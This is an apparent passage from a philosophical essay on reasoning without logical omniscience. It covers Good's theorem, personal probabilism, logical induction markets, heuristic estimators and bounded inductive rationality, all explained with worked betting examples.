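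Suppose someone has to make a decision on Wednesday and can look up a relevant fact on Tuesday without giving anything up. Good's theorem states that by their credences on Monday, they should never expect to do worse by looking. Every option they could have chosen without looking is still available afterwards, and they will switch only to an option that is better by their updated credences. Looking is therefore at least as good as not looking when averaged over the possible answers, and it is strictly better if they give some credence to an answer that would change their choice. The theorem assumes that they will update by conditionalization and then maximise expected utility.

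A limited agent always needs time and effort to get logical information, but it can still use the theorem to decide how much thinking to do. It should think whenever the expected benefit is greater than the value of the time and effort required. Suppose somebody can bet on the result of a calculation in binary arithmetic. By their own credences, betting on a guess is worth 80 cents and betting after doing the calculation is worth $2.40, so the calculation adds $1.60. If they value the time and effort of each step at 25 cents, a six-step calculation costs $1.50 and is worth doing. A seven-step calculation would cost $1.75, so they should guess instead.

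Savage wanted to apply this reasoning to the digits of π but could not, because his axioms did not allow anyone to be unsure of a digit. Under Personal Probabilism, a person can have a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a digit and use these credences to decide whether to calculate it.

The effort reasoning takes also explains why the same ignorance can be irrational in one person but not in another. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and would have no excuse for doubting De Morgan's laws, the rules for denying "and" and "or" statements, but a first-year student might need half an hour to derive one. We therefore do not need a general boundary between obvious and obscure logical truths.

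David Christensen gives an example that seems to require more. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and also that she is near one, but fails to conclude that she is in danger. She is plainly being irrational, and Christensen argues that an agent who eliminated every failure of this kind would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, replies that Kelly is at fault because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Dogramaci holds that people have no duty to fill their minds with consequences that neither interest them nor ought to. Good's theorem supports a similar verdict, since Kelly's inference takes almost no effort and could save her life, whereas most logical truths will never affect a decision she makes.

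Pettigrew also gives a version of Good's theorem for accuracy, which says that people expect free information to make their credences more accurate. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a theorem expects a squared error of 0.24, and finding out whether the theorem is true would reduce the error to zero. This gives people a reason to do mathematics even when no bet depends on the answer, though they have to decide how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth.

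These rules work best when the agent knows roughly how long the reasoning will take. Someone betting on a piece of arithmetic can count the steps in advance, but a mathematician looking for a proof usually does not know how long it will be, or whether there is one. Estimating these things also takes thought, which raises Savage's worry about an endless regress. In practice people stop the regress with rough habits, such as giving up on a crossword clue after ten minutes, but the theorem does not specify which habits they should have.

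### What the weakened norm still forbids

Dogramaci objects that a norm of this kind is empty. However obvious a statement is, somebody might not have ruled out that it is false, and we would then have to accept that their doubt is not irrational. Dogramaci aims the objection at a closely related proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams, which uses the ways an agent thinks the world might be, but it applies equally to Personal Probabilism.

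Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There is no statement that *everyone* must be certain of, but it does not follow that nobody must be certain of anything. Pettigrew has proved many times that "if *p* then *q*" implies "if not *q* then not *p*", and has therefore ruled out every world where the implication fails, so Pettigrew must give it a credence of 1. Someone in this position could still break the norm, because the reasoning that rules out worlds is separate from the process that sets credences. A lapse between them might leave a person with a credence of 0.5 in something they have just proved.

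The reply succeeds as long as ruling out a world is different from ceasing to believe in it. If having a credence above 0 in a statement were enough to show that the agent had not ruled out a world where it was true, then having any doubt would be enough to excuse it. Pettigrew suggests that an agent rules out a world when a reliable mental process excludes it, but does not insist on this account. Dogramaci's own solution, which also builds on Hacking, uses rules for revising credences over time instead of the list of worlds. One such rule is to become certain of a logical truth on acquiring a proof of it.

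Under a reasonable account of ruling out, many sets of credences still violate the norm. Anyone who understands the word "not" has ruled out a day on which it both rains and does not rain, so credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are still irrational. A credence of 0.3 in C is also irrational once the agent has seen that C means "A or B". The people who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller also violate the norm if they understood that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

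But the norm is more lenient than the original axioms towards dogmatic agents. An agent might be certain, for no reason, that the quadrillionth decimal of π is a 7. It satisfies the original axioms only if the digit is a 7, but it satisfies the norm whatever the digit is, because it gives no weight to the other possibilities. Good's theorem gives it no reason to check, because by its own credences a calculation could not change its mind. Personal Probabilism permits the cautious credence of 0.1 in each digit, but we need a further principle about evidence to criticise the dogmatic agent.

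Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, doubts that either argument can justify a norm, because a "guaranteed" loss can mean too many things. The loss might have to occur in every logically possible world, for example, or only in every world where the agent has its actual credences. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.5, but they are only 80% sure that it is. They will sell for 80 cents a ticket that pays $1 if their credence is 0.5, and they will lose 20 cents in every world where they have their actual credences. Most of us would not call this person irrational, so we look for another reading. But if we choose a reading because it classifies the right people as irrational, Mahtani argues, we can no longer use the argument to show that they are irrational.

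Hacking and Pettigrew have a partial answer, because they derive their list of worlds from the idea that rationality is about doing well from one's own viewpoint, rather than choosing it simply by its verdicts. They can therefore excuse the person who is unsure of their own credences, since that person has not ruled out having a different credence in rain. However, someone like Smithies, who thinks that the truth of a logical claim is enough to justify certainty in it, will reject the idea and keep the original list, and the betting argument cannot settle that disagreement.

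Critics also suspect that the norm is still too strong and brings back the original problem, because a statement could be true in all of an agent's personally possible worlds without the agent realising it, and the norm would still require certainty. Pettigrew answers that this cannot happen, because the agent must have ruled out every world where the statement is false.

The exam timetable suggests that even the weaker norm can require certainty about things that are very hard to work out. Suppose someone knows which exams clash and has ruled out every arrangement that puts two clashing exams in the same slot. If every remaining arrangement puts exams 17 and 80 together, the norm requires this person to be certain that the two exams share a slot, even though working that out could take an enormous search. Pettigrew might say that the person has not ruled out an arrangement until they have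 examined it. But discovering what C means ruled out four worlds at once, and if a discovery can do that, learning about a clash can rule out millions of arrangements.

The same case is a problem for Hacking's original test. A bookmaker who starts with only the person's list of clashes but has a much faster computer could find the connection between exams 17 and 80 and be sure of winning. To excuse the person, the test must also limit how much the bookmaker can compute.

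## Logical induction, which limits the bookmaker

The bookmaker who works out that exams 17 and 80 must share a slot wins by having a faster computer. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that limits the bookmaker's computing power. The agent has to be safe only from bookmakers who can work out their bets efficiently, and only in the long run.

The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a method of reasoning about logic. Its own method was designed to have only two of them: a program can compute the credences, and no one can run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten of the other properties turned out to follow from these two.

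### A market in sentences

On each day *n*, the agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the agent's credence in the sentence, and the agent will buy or sell $1 tickets on the sentence at that price. In Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any one day, so the agent can write each day's nonzero prices as a finite list.

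Meanwhile a second program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of proved sentences. For example, on day *n* it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. Every theorem appears eventually, though some extremely late.

The bookmakers are traders. A trader is a program that writes a set of orders each day, and the orders may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if it can write its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The choice of polynomial time is partly for convenience. A stricter limit on traders would allow a less capable agent that needs less computation.

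Many tickets take a long time to settle, and some never do, so we need a way to value them in the meantime. On day *n*, a trader's cash and tickets have a definite value in each world that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published so far true. These worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that the published proofs determine which ones remain open, rather than the agent's own reasoning.

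A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds open on each day, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has paid. Afterwards, each ticket is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

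Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove or refute. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but settles neither A nor B. Ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the tickets are together worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the market only if its total gains grow without limit, so one such bargain is not exploitation.

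A sequence of market prices is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market. The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

### How the agent finds its prices

The proof gives a recipe:

1. List the traders. Pair every possible program with every polynomial. On day *n*, run the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows, and if it has not produced valid orders by then, count it as placing none. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
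2. Cap their budgets. For each trader and each whole number *b*, make a copy that can lose at most *b* dollars. The copy scales down any order that could cost more than it has left in some open world, and it stops trading if it runs out. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so at least one of its copies has a budget large enough never to interfere.
3. Combine them into one firm. Multiply the orders of trader number *k* with budget *b* by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and add all the orders together. Trader *k* joins on day *k*, which keeps each day's work finite. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any copy gains without limit, the firm does too, because the other copies can lose at most $2 between them.
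4. Set prices against the firm. On day *n*, find prices at which the firm's orders gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Its total gains then stay below $1 for ever. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

The agent can carry out the last step even though the firm's orders depend on prices it has not chosen yet, because it can read the formula that determines the orders from the prices. The agent's search relies on a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of tickets the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The agent searches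 through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these, which is why the recipe allows a gain of 1/2ⁿ.

Suppose the firm orders 3 × (0.7 − price) tickets on some sentence. It buys below 70 cents and sells above, so the agent sets the price at 70 cents, where the firm orders nothing. The agent in effect adopts the pooled opinion of the traders. It learns because traders that have made money can place larger orders and so influence the price more, while those that have lost their budgets drop out.

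### Why orders must change smoothly

Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so by definition a small enough change in price must produce only a small change in a trader's order. Without this condition, some sentences would have no safe price.

Gödel's methods make it possible to write the sentence "The price of this sentence on day 100 is below 50 cents" in arithmetic. A trader who could buy one ticket if the price was below 50 cents, and sell one otherwise, would make money at every price. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and the trader's ticket pays $1. If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is false and the trader keeps the 50 cents from the sale.

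A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. It might buy one ticket when the price is below 49 cents, sell one when it is above 51, and taper its orders in between, reaching zero at 50. If there is one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's prices tend to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

The condition amounts to assuming that traders can see prices only to finite precision. This helps the agent substantially, because a bookmaker who could react to the exact price would still win on these sentences.

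### Remote digits of π

For each *n*, let S*ₙ* be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. S*ₙ* is easy to write down, but the obvious way to check it takes far longer than an efficient trader has on day *n*.

Suppose the agent prices each new sentence at 20 cents. A trader sells one ticket, waits for the deductive process to settle it, and then sells a ticket on the newest sentence. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader keeps 20 cents nine times out of ten and loses 80 cents the other time. Its average gain per ticket is

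0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 cents.

If the agent kept asking 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. The trader might lose money at first, but only a limited amount, and afterwards its gains would grow without limit. The price of S*ₙ* on day *n* must therefore tend to 10 cents.

At 10 cents, a trader can profit only by picking out digits for which 7 is more or less common than usual. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the share of true sentences tends to one tenth in any infinite selection of the sentences made by an efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices. It does not prove that the digits of π satisfy this assumption.

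Each S*ₙ* is true or false from the start. Once the deductive process settles the digit, the price of S*ₙ* moves from near 0.1 towards 0 or 1. Until then, the agent should have a credence of one tenth, even though the probability axioms forbid it.

The criterion also rules out some dogmatic agents that Personal Probabilism permits. If an agent is certain that each of these digits is a 7, a trader can sell it tickets for $1 each and keep the dollar nine times out of ten.

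### The main theorems

The other theorems have similar proofs. If the property failed, some efficient trader could profit from the failure again and again.

Every sentence's price converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 20 cents each time.

The final prices are probabilistically coherent, as long as the theory behind the deductive process is consistent. Suppose, as in the die example, that A and B cannot both be true but the prices settle at 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for "A or B". A trader could then repeat the same Dutch book every day. The proof therefore uses de Finetti's bets to rule out permanent violations of the probability axioms.

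Demski had already published a program that achieves coherence in the limit in 2012. The more interesting property of logical inductors is that they learn to believe theorems before the proofs arrive. Suppose some efficient program writes out a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and all of them are theorems. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* tends to 1, however long the proofs are. The first sentence might take a day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred, but the agent eventually comes to believe each new sentence by its day in the sequence. If it did not, a trader could profit by buying the underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

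The agent also learns relations between sentences it cannot yet settle. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic can prove this for each input separately. On day *n*, the agent has credences in the three possible outputs for input *n*, and their sum approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if nobody will know the outputs for centuries.

The calibration guarantee applies to any efficiently generated sequence of sentences that are all provable or refutable. If the agent gives infinitely many of them a credence near 0.8 when they are due, the running share of true sentences among those comes near 0.8 infinitely often. If that share converges, its limit is near 0.8.

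The share of true sentences may fail to settle even when the agent is reasoning well. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and those in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. A credence of one half is right for each new sentence until its digit is known. But if a cluster of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of all the sentences up to the end of that cluster are true, and the agent looks badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that the agent's average error tends to zero for sequences with good feedback, where an efficient program can find out how earlier predictions turned out before the next one is due.

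Finally, the agent trusts its later beliefs. Its credence in the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches the credence it expects to have in that sentence on a chosen later day. It therefore does not keep thinking a sentence is unlikely while expecting to find it likely tomorrow. Roughly, its current credence in a sentence, conditional on later having a credence above 0.95 in it, is at least about 0.95. The precise theorem uses a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one at 0.95, because an agent should not trust its later opinion of a sentence that refers to that opinion.

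### What happens to the coherence argument

A logical inductor for arithmetic violates the probability axioms every day, because no program can compute credences that satisfy them and give every theorem of arithmetic a credence of 1. The constructed agent prices all but finitely many sentences at 0, including infinitely many theorems. Anyone who knows one of these theorems can get a free ticket that is certain to pay $1.

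A logical inductor can also give a conjunction a higher credence than one of its parts. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine it giving "A and B" a credence of 0.12 on day 17 while giving B only 0.01. The usual formula for the credence in A given B divides the first number by the second, which would yield 12, so they cap the result at 1.

Classical Dutch books against the agent therefore exist every day, but no efficient trader with limited losses can make an unlimited profit from them. The original coherence argument treats a single sure loss as a sign of irrationality. Logical induction uses a weaker premise, that an agent is irrational if an efficient trader can make an unlimited profit from it with limited losses. This premise leads to the logical induction criterion, and the probability axioms then apply only to the credences that the agent approaches over time.

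This resolves the dilemma about limited agents, since a program can meet the new standard without being absurdly dogmatic. But the new standard is much weaker at any particular moment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. For example, we could set every price to 0 on day 23 without violating the criterion.

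An actual agent has credences for only finitely many days. Some logical inductor has the same credences on those days, whatever they are, so the criterion cannot show that the agent has ever been irrational. This is true even of someone who gives a sentence and its negation credences of 0.6 each for a lifetime, although those credences are irrational from the start according to the original Dutch book argument and Personal Probabilism. I think the criterion is more useful for testing methods of forming credences than for testing people's credences.

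The same limitation applies to the exam timetable. Whether a trader is efficient depends on how its running time grows over an endless series of problems. For a single timetable, an efficient trader can have the answer built in. It will win money once, which the criterion permits. The criterion therefore does not determine whether the person who missed the link between exams 17 and 80 was irrational.

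### No useful speed

The theorems about prices on day *n* describe what happens as *n* grows, but they don't give a bound on how large *n* must be for this to happen. The trader that would correct a particular mistake may be far down the list, with a tiny weight. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction also requires an extremely large amount of computation. To check one set of prices for *m* sentences, the agent may have to consider 2ᵐ combinations of truth values, and it tries one set of prices after another until one works. It also does not decide which questions to work on, as an agent with choices to make would have to.

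Some of the slowness is unavoidable. No program can compute credences that obey the axioms and give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that a program can approach them in the limit. A logical inductor's prices approach such credences, so its final prices are not computable. This means no program can compute, for every sentence, a day by which the price will be within 0.01 of its final value, since we could use such a program to compute the final prices.

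Mercier and colleagues say that credences computable only in the limit are useless in practice, because "a miss here is as good as a mile". They note that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. This is a strong objection to relying on the final prices. A defender of logical induction can answer that its main theorems concern prices on the day a sentence is due, long before the final price is known. However, those theorems do not give a rate of convergence either.

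Even with unlimited time, a logical inductor does not become certain of every true generalisation. For any computable function *f*, a logical inductor reasoning about Peano arithmetic learns over time to be confident on day *n* that no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols leads to a contradiction. But its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent ends up strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that statement.

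An agent that we could run has to do without the requirement that the credence in a generalisation equal the limit of the credences in longer and longer lists of its instances. Mercier and colleagues prove that for arithmetic this requirement, together with the usual axioms, forces a credence of 1 in every true sentence and 0 in every false one. No program can even approach such credences in the limit.

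### When both sides have the same limits

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, studies a simpler market in which the seller may have no more computing power than the buyer. The seller posts a price *f*(*x*) for each string *x*, the buyer chooses a quantity *g*(*x*), and the true payoff *F*(*x*) is revealed later. The buyer's gain on all strings of length *n* is

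*b*(*n*) = Σ *g*(*x*)(*F*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)).

In the strict version, the prices allow bounded arbitrage if some buyer within the computing limit has a *b*(*n*) that is never negative and is positive for infinitely many *n*. A looser version ignores negligible gains and losses.

Suppose each string is a formula of propositional logic, and its ticket pays $1 if the formula is satisfiable. If an efficient program sets the prices and P does not equal NP, some efficient buyer gains more than a fixed amount at infinitely many string lengths. This follows from a 2007 theorem by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, hard instances are easy to find. The buyer might still lose money at other lengths, and MacFie considers it unclear whether sellers can avoid arbitrage in the full sense.

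A logical inductor avoids this problem only because it uses much more computing power than the traders. If an efficient program could compute its prices, a trader could run that program before placing its orders and find out whether the day's sentence, "my price today is below 50 cents", would be true. The trader could buy if it would be true and sell if it would be false, making at least 50 cents either way. By waiting for each ticket to be settled before trading again, it could limit its losses and exploit the market. The continuity condition would not prevent this, because the trader would order a fixed number of tickets regardless of the posted price.

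The theorem therefore describes an agent with more computing power than the bookmakers it faces. That is a reasonable model of a research community that checks its beliefs against many simple rules of thumb, but the theorem is less reassuring for an agent whose opponents have as much computing power as it does.

MacFie also restricts the market to questions that some program can settle, because a bet on an undecidable sentence may never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this restriction by valuing unsettled tickets in every open world. This lets them treat all of arithmetic, but some of the profits they count as exploitation could never be collected by any trader.

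### Heuristic estimators

Another approach starts from the reasons for an estimate instead of from bets. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and returns a number. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) lists six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up in the way that averages do.
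- A proof that a quantity is at least zero can be turned into an argument that the estimator respects.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- Without an argument that two quantities are related, the estimator treats them as independent.

For example, if two remote digits of π each have an estimated chance of 0.1 of being a 7, the estimated chance that both are 7s should be 0.01 unless some argument connects them. No known estimator had all six properties when the paper appeared.

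*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds two conditions. The first, iterated estimation, applies to an estimator that has seen only some of the arguments. Its present estimate should equal its expected estimate after seeing all of them. If its estimate is 90.5 now, its expected estimate after one more argument should also be 90.5. The second, error orthogonality, requires, roughly, that an estimator's errors not be predictable from its other estimates. If its estimate of one quantity were predictably too low whenever its estimate of another was high, it should already have corrected the first estimate.

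Iterated estimation closely resembles a logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs. Being hard to exploit makes a logical inductor satisfy its version of the condition, but only in the limit, whereas an estimator has to satisfy the condition exactly for each quantity and set of arguments. A good heuristic estimator, if someone can build one, would therefore be much more informative about single questions.

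They would also make it clearer why an estimate changed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that their agent's updates to its credences are not very transparent. Its price for a sentence may rise because thousands of traders changed their orders, with no argument a person could inspect.

Logical induction was still a standard reference in 2026. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as "one answer" to logical uncertainty. Levine suggests using it for programs that can read one another's code and must decide whether to cooperate, since a program may need some degree of confidence in what another will do before it can prove anything. Mercier and colleagues still consider defining a computable probability function that learns logic an open problem. One idea they suggest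 exploring is to require only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B", without having to know every theorem in advance.

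## Choosing well without logical omniscience

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities to logical sentences, but an agent has to choose between actions. The VNM theorem must also be modified, because it treats two descriptions of the same lottery as one object even when the agent can't tell that they are equivalent.

One reply is that the axioms need no repair, because they restrict what an agent chooses, not how it chooses. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that habits, plans and rules of thumb can lead people to the option with the highest expected utility with almost no effort. For example, someone who has decided to walk to the shop can keep walking without reconsidering the decision. On this view, people might satisfy the axioms most of the time without being logically omniscient.

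That is plausible for shopping, but the same textbook describes a harder case. Someone offers you £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", and that answer follows from arithmetic you already accept. Under the standard theory you should say it, but no habit will help you find it.

### Weakening the money pump

In 2017 Demski hoped to do for preferences what logical induction had done for beliefs, by finishing the derivation from losses alone and then weakening it for agents with limited computing power. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, was not optimistic.

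Demski thought a single argument for both probability and expected utility was close, except that it could not yet justify a few axioms. This suggested that an agent could avoid every such loss and still might not need an ordinary probability function and utility function. If so, researchers trying to adapt expected utility to limited agents would be adapting the wrong theory. Demski's best hope was a decision theory for logical uncertainty that stays consistent over time, without an arbitrary setting for how long to think before acting. Another participant in the discussion added that money-pump arguments tacitly rely on unlimited computation and a view of the world from outside it, so redoing them without those assumptions might show what an agent inside the world is like.

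Garrabrant answered that expected utility is already well understood. Logical uncertainty is probability theory for reasoners with limited resources, so it made sense that a weaker Dutch book would help. The hard problem about choice is of another kind, because the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Even if Demski's plan worked, it would yield preferences over worlds that contain the agent, and existing theory combined with a logical inductor could nearly supply those already. (Garrabrant also suspected that Dutch books had justified logical induction after the fact rather than inspired it, but did not press the point.)

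An example that Garrabrant published the same year shows why a logical inductor is not enough for choosing well. Every day an agent can take $5 or $10. It uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate what it would get given each choice, and takes whichever looks better. Suppose one trader has most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet is called off if the agent takes the $5. The agent sees the prices and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. The agent therefore takes the $5 every day, even though the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

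Forcing the agent to occasionally try each option at random would expose the trader, but random trials are dangerous when an option might be disastrous. They can also mislead the agent if others are trying to predict what it will do, because a random act is harder to predict than a deliberate one.

Demski's generalized Dutch book, which came out of this project, supports a theory close to the classical one, but with infinitesimals allowed. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* concedes that this outcome favours Garrabrant's view, and leaves logical uncertainty for later. So Garrabrant seems to have been right that a new derivation would not uncover a very different theory. Limits on computing power might still lead to a good standard for choice by another route.

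### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposed such a standard. The agent faces a sequence of decisions. In round *t* it sees a finite list of options, chooses one, estimates the reward as *eₜ*, and then receives the actual reward *rₜ*, which is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a recommended option and a promised reward *hₜ* in each round. The hypotheses might be all the programs that run within some time limit.

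The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* The average of *eₜ* − *rₜ* over the first *T* rounds tends to zero or less as *T* grows.
- *Coverage.* Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have tested it, by taking the option it recommends, in infinitely many rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of *rₜ* − *hₜ* over those tests, must fall without limit.

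The agent can therefore keep ignoring a hypothesis that predicts better outcomes than the agent expects only if that hypothesis keeps failing its tests. Once the hypothesis no longer predicts better outcomes than the agent expects, the agent doesn't need to test it further.

If the agent dropped the promises and simply followed the rule with the highest average reward, it could choose the worse rule, because the rules may have been tested in different rounds. Suppose each option is a number, and the reward is the number chosen. One rule always picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first rule only in rounds where every number is small, that rule will have the lower average. Promises correct for this, because the first rule can promise 0.4 when 0.4 is the largest number available, and it will keep that promise.

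Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with digits of π. In round *t*, the agent can either take a sure payment or bet on the binary digit at position 2*ᵗ*, which pays the digit's value, 0 or 1. If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6 and the agent cannot predict the digits, it should bet when the sure payment is 0.3 and decline when it is 0.6.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. It never breaks a promise, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least the sure payment.
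2. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. About half the digits are 1s, so its tests earn 0.5 on average and its record rises. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.49. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
3. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 in one kind of round and 0.6 in the other, an average of 0.55. Since it may not overestimate, it must actually earn that much. Always betting earns 0.5 and always taking the sure payment earns 0.45, so it has to learn when to do which.

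The argument assumes that the rounds in which the agent tests the second hypothesis are unrelated to the digits, which is reasonable if the agent cannot predict the digits. It does not apply to a single bet, so the theory does not settle a one-time choice between a sure 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They require an agent to *learn* to treat such digits as even bets, but it need not do so from the start.

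### An auction for control

To show that a program can meet the standard, Oesterheld and colleagues run an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*t* × *i*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *t*.

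Hypotheses can overpay only with money from their allowances. Under the formula above, the allowances total less than 24 over the first million rounds, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by less than 0.000024 per round on average. Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited amount over time. So if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the winning bid but lacks the money to outbid the winner, it must have lost an unlimited amount in earlier tests, as the coverage condition requires.

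The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Without this extra time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would then never test the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis kept predicting a higher reward than the agent expected.

The theory also gives an answer in some cases where the agent's own choice affects what its options are worth. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would therefore prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option almost always, because the hypothesis recommending it correctly predicts a payoff of 0.5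 every time, while the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

This works because the theory uses only rewards that the agent actually receives. In much of the literature on learning, the agent's goal is instead to minimise regret, the gap between its reward and what another option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent that is sure to take option A gets 0.75 but could have had 1 from option B. An agent that is sure to take B gets only 0.25, but A would have given the same. The first agent has a regret of 0.25 and the second has none, so minimising regret means taking B and getting a third as much reward.

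The $5 and $10 problem also disappears. An agent that takes the $5 must test the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), because it keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent can expect from the $5. In the market, the trader never lost its bet against the $10 because the agent never took the $10. To that extent, the theory answers Garrabrant's objection about agents that are part of their world.

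### Games between such agents

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1/3.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two boundedly rational inductive agents can come to cooperate almost all the time. More generally, such agents can approach any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. Conversely, each agent's average reward in the long run is at least that guaranteed amount.

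In the proof, both agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate a reward of, say, 0.6. In a few rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise it more than 0.6, and the other defects in exactly those rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 therefore gets only 1/3 each time the agent tests it. Its record falls without limit, so the agent may ignore it and keep cooperating.

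Oesterheld and colleagues count this result in the theory's favour, because many other learning rules always end in defection. But a hypothesis that recommends defecting would have earned the reward it predicted in the ordinary rounds, when the other player was cooperating. The agent rejects that hypothesis only because every test of it took place under unusual conditions, which the standard permits. The theorem shows that agents who meet the standard can end up cooperating, but they might equally end up defecting nearly all the time.

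### How much of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem returns

The two conditions include none of the four VNM axioms, but an agent that meets them still comes to satisfy the axioms in a limited sense. Suppose every option is a lottery over rewards, and the hypotheses can calculate the expected rewards efficiently. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward will almost surely be at least as high as if it had always chosen the best lottery. The share of rounds in which it chooses a clearly worse lottery must therefore shrink to zero. Its choices come to match a ranking of lotteries by expected reward, which satisfies all four axioms.

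This is not an argument for the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from preferences, whereas here the rewards are numbers from the start, and the agent's performance is measured by their average. Independence follows from averaging the rewards, so someone who doubts independence could reasonably object to that measure.

The axioms also apply only in the long run. An agent could choose badly for the first billion rounds, start the auction afterwards and still meet the standard, just as any finite set of prices is compatible with logical induction. The agent has no credences, because it estimates only the reward for the choice it makes. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could also make its beliefs coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.

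### Preferences that depend on descriptions

Economists have instead kept expected utility but let the agent misunderstand its options. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not a 1, the standard theory predicts that a rational person will take the box, though most people would want to know the digit first.

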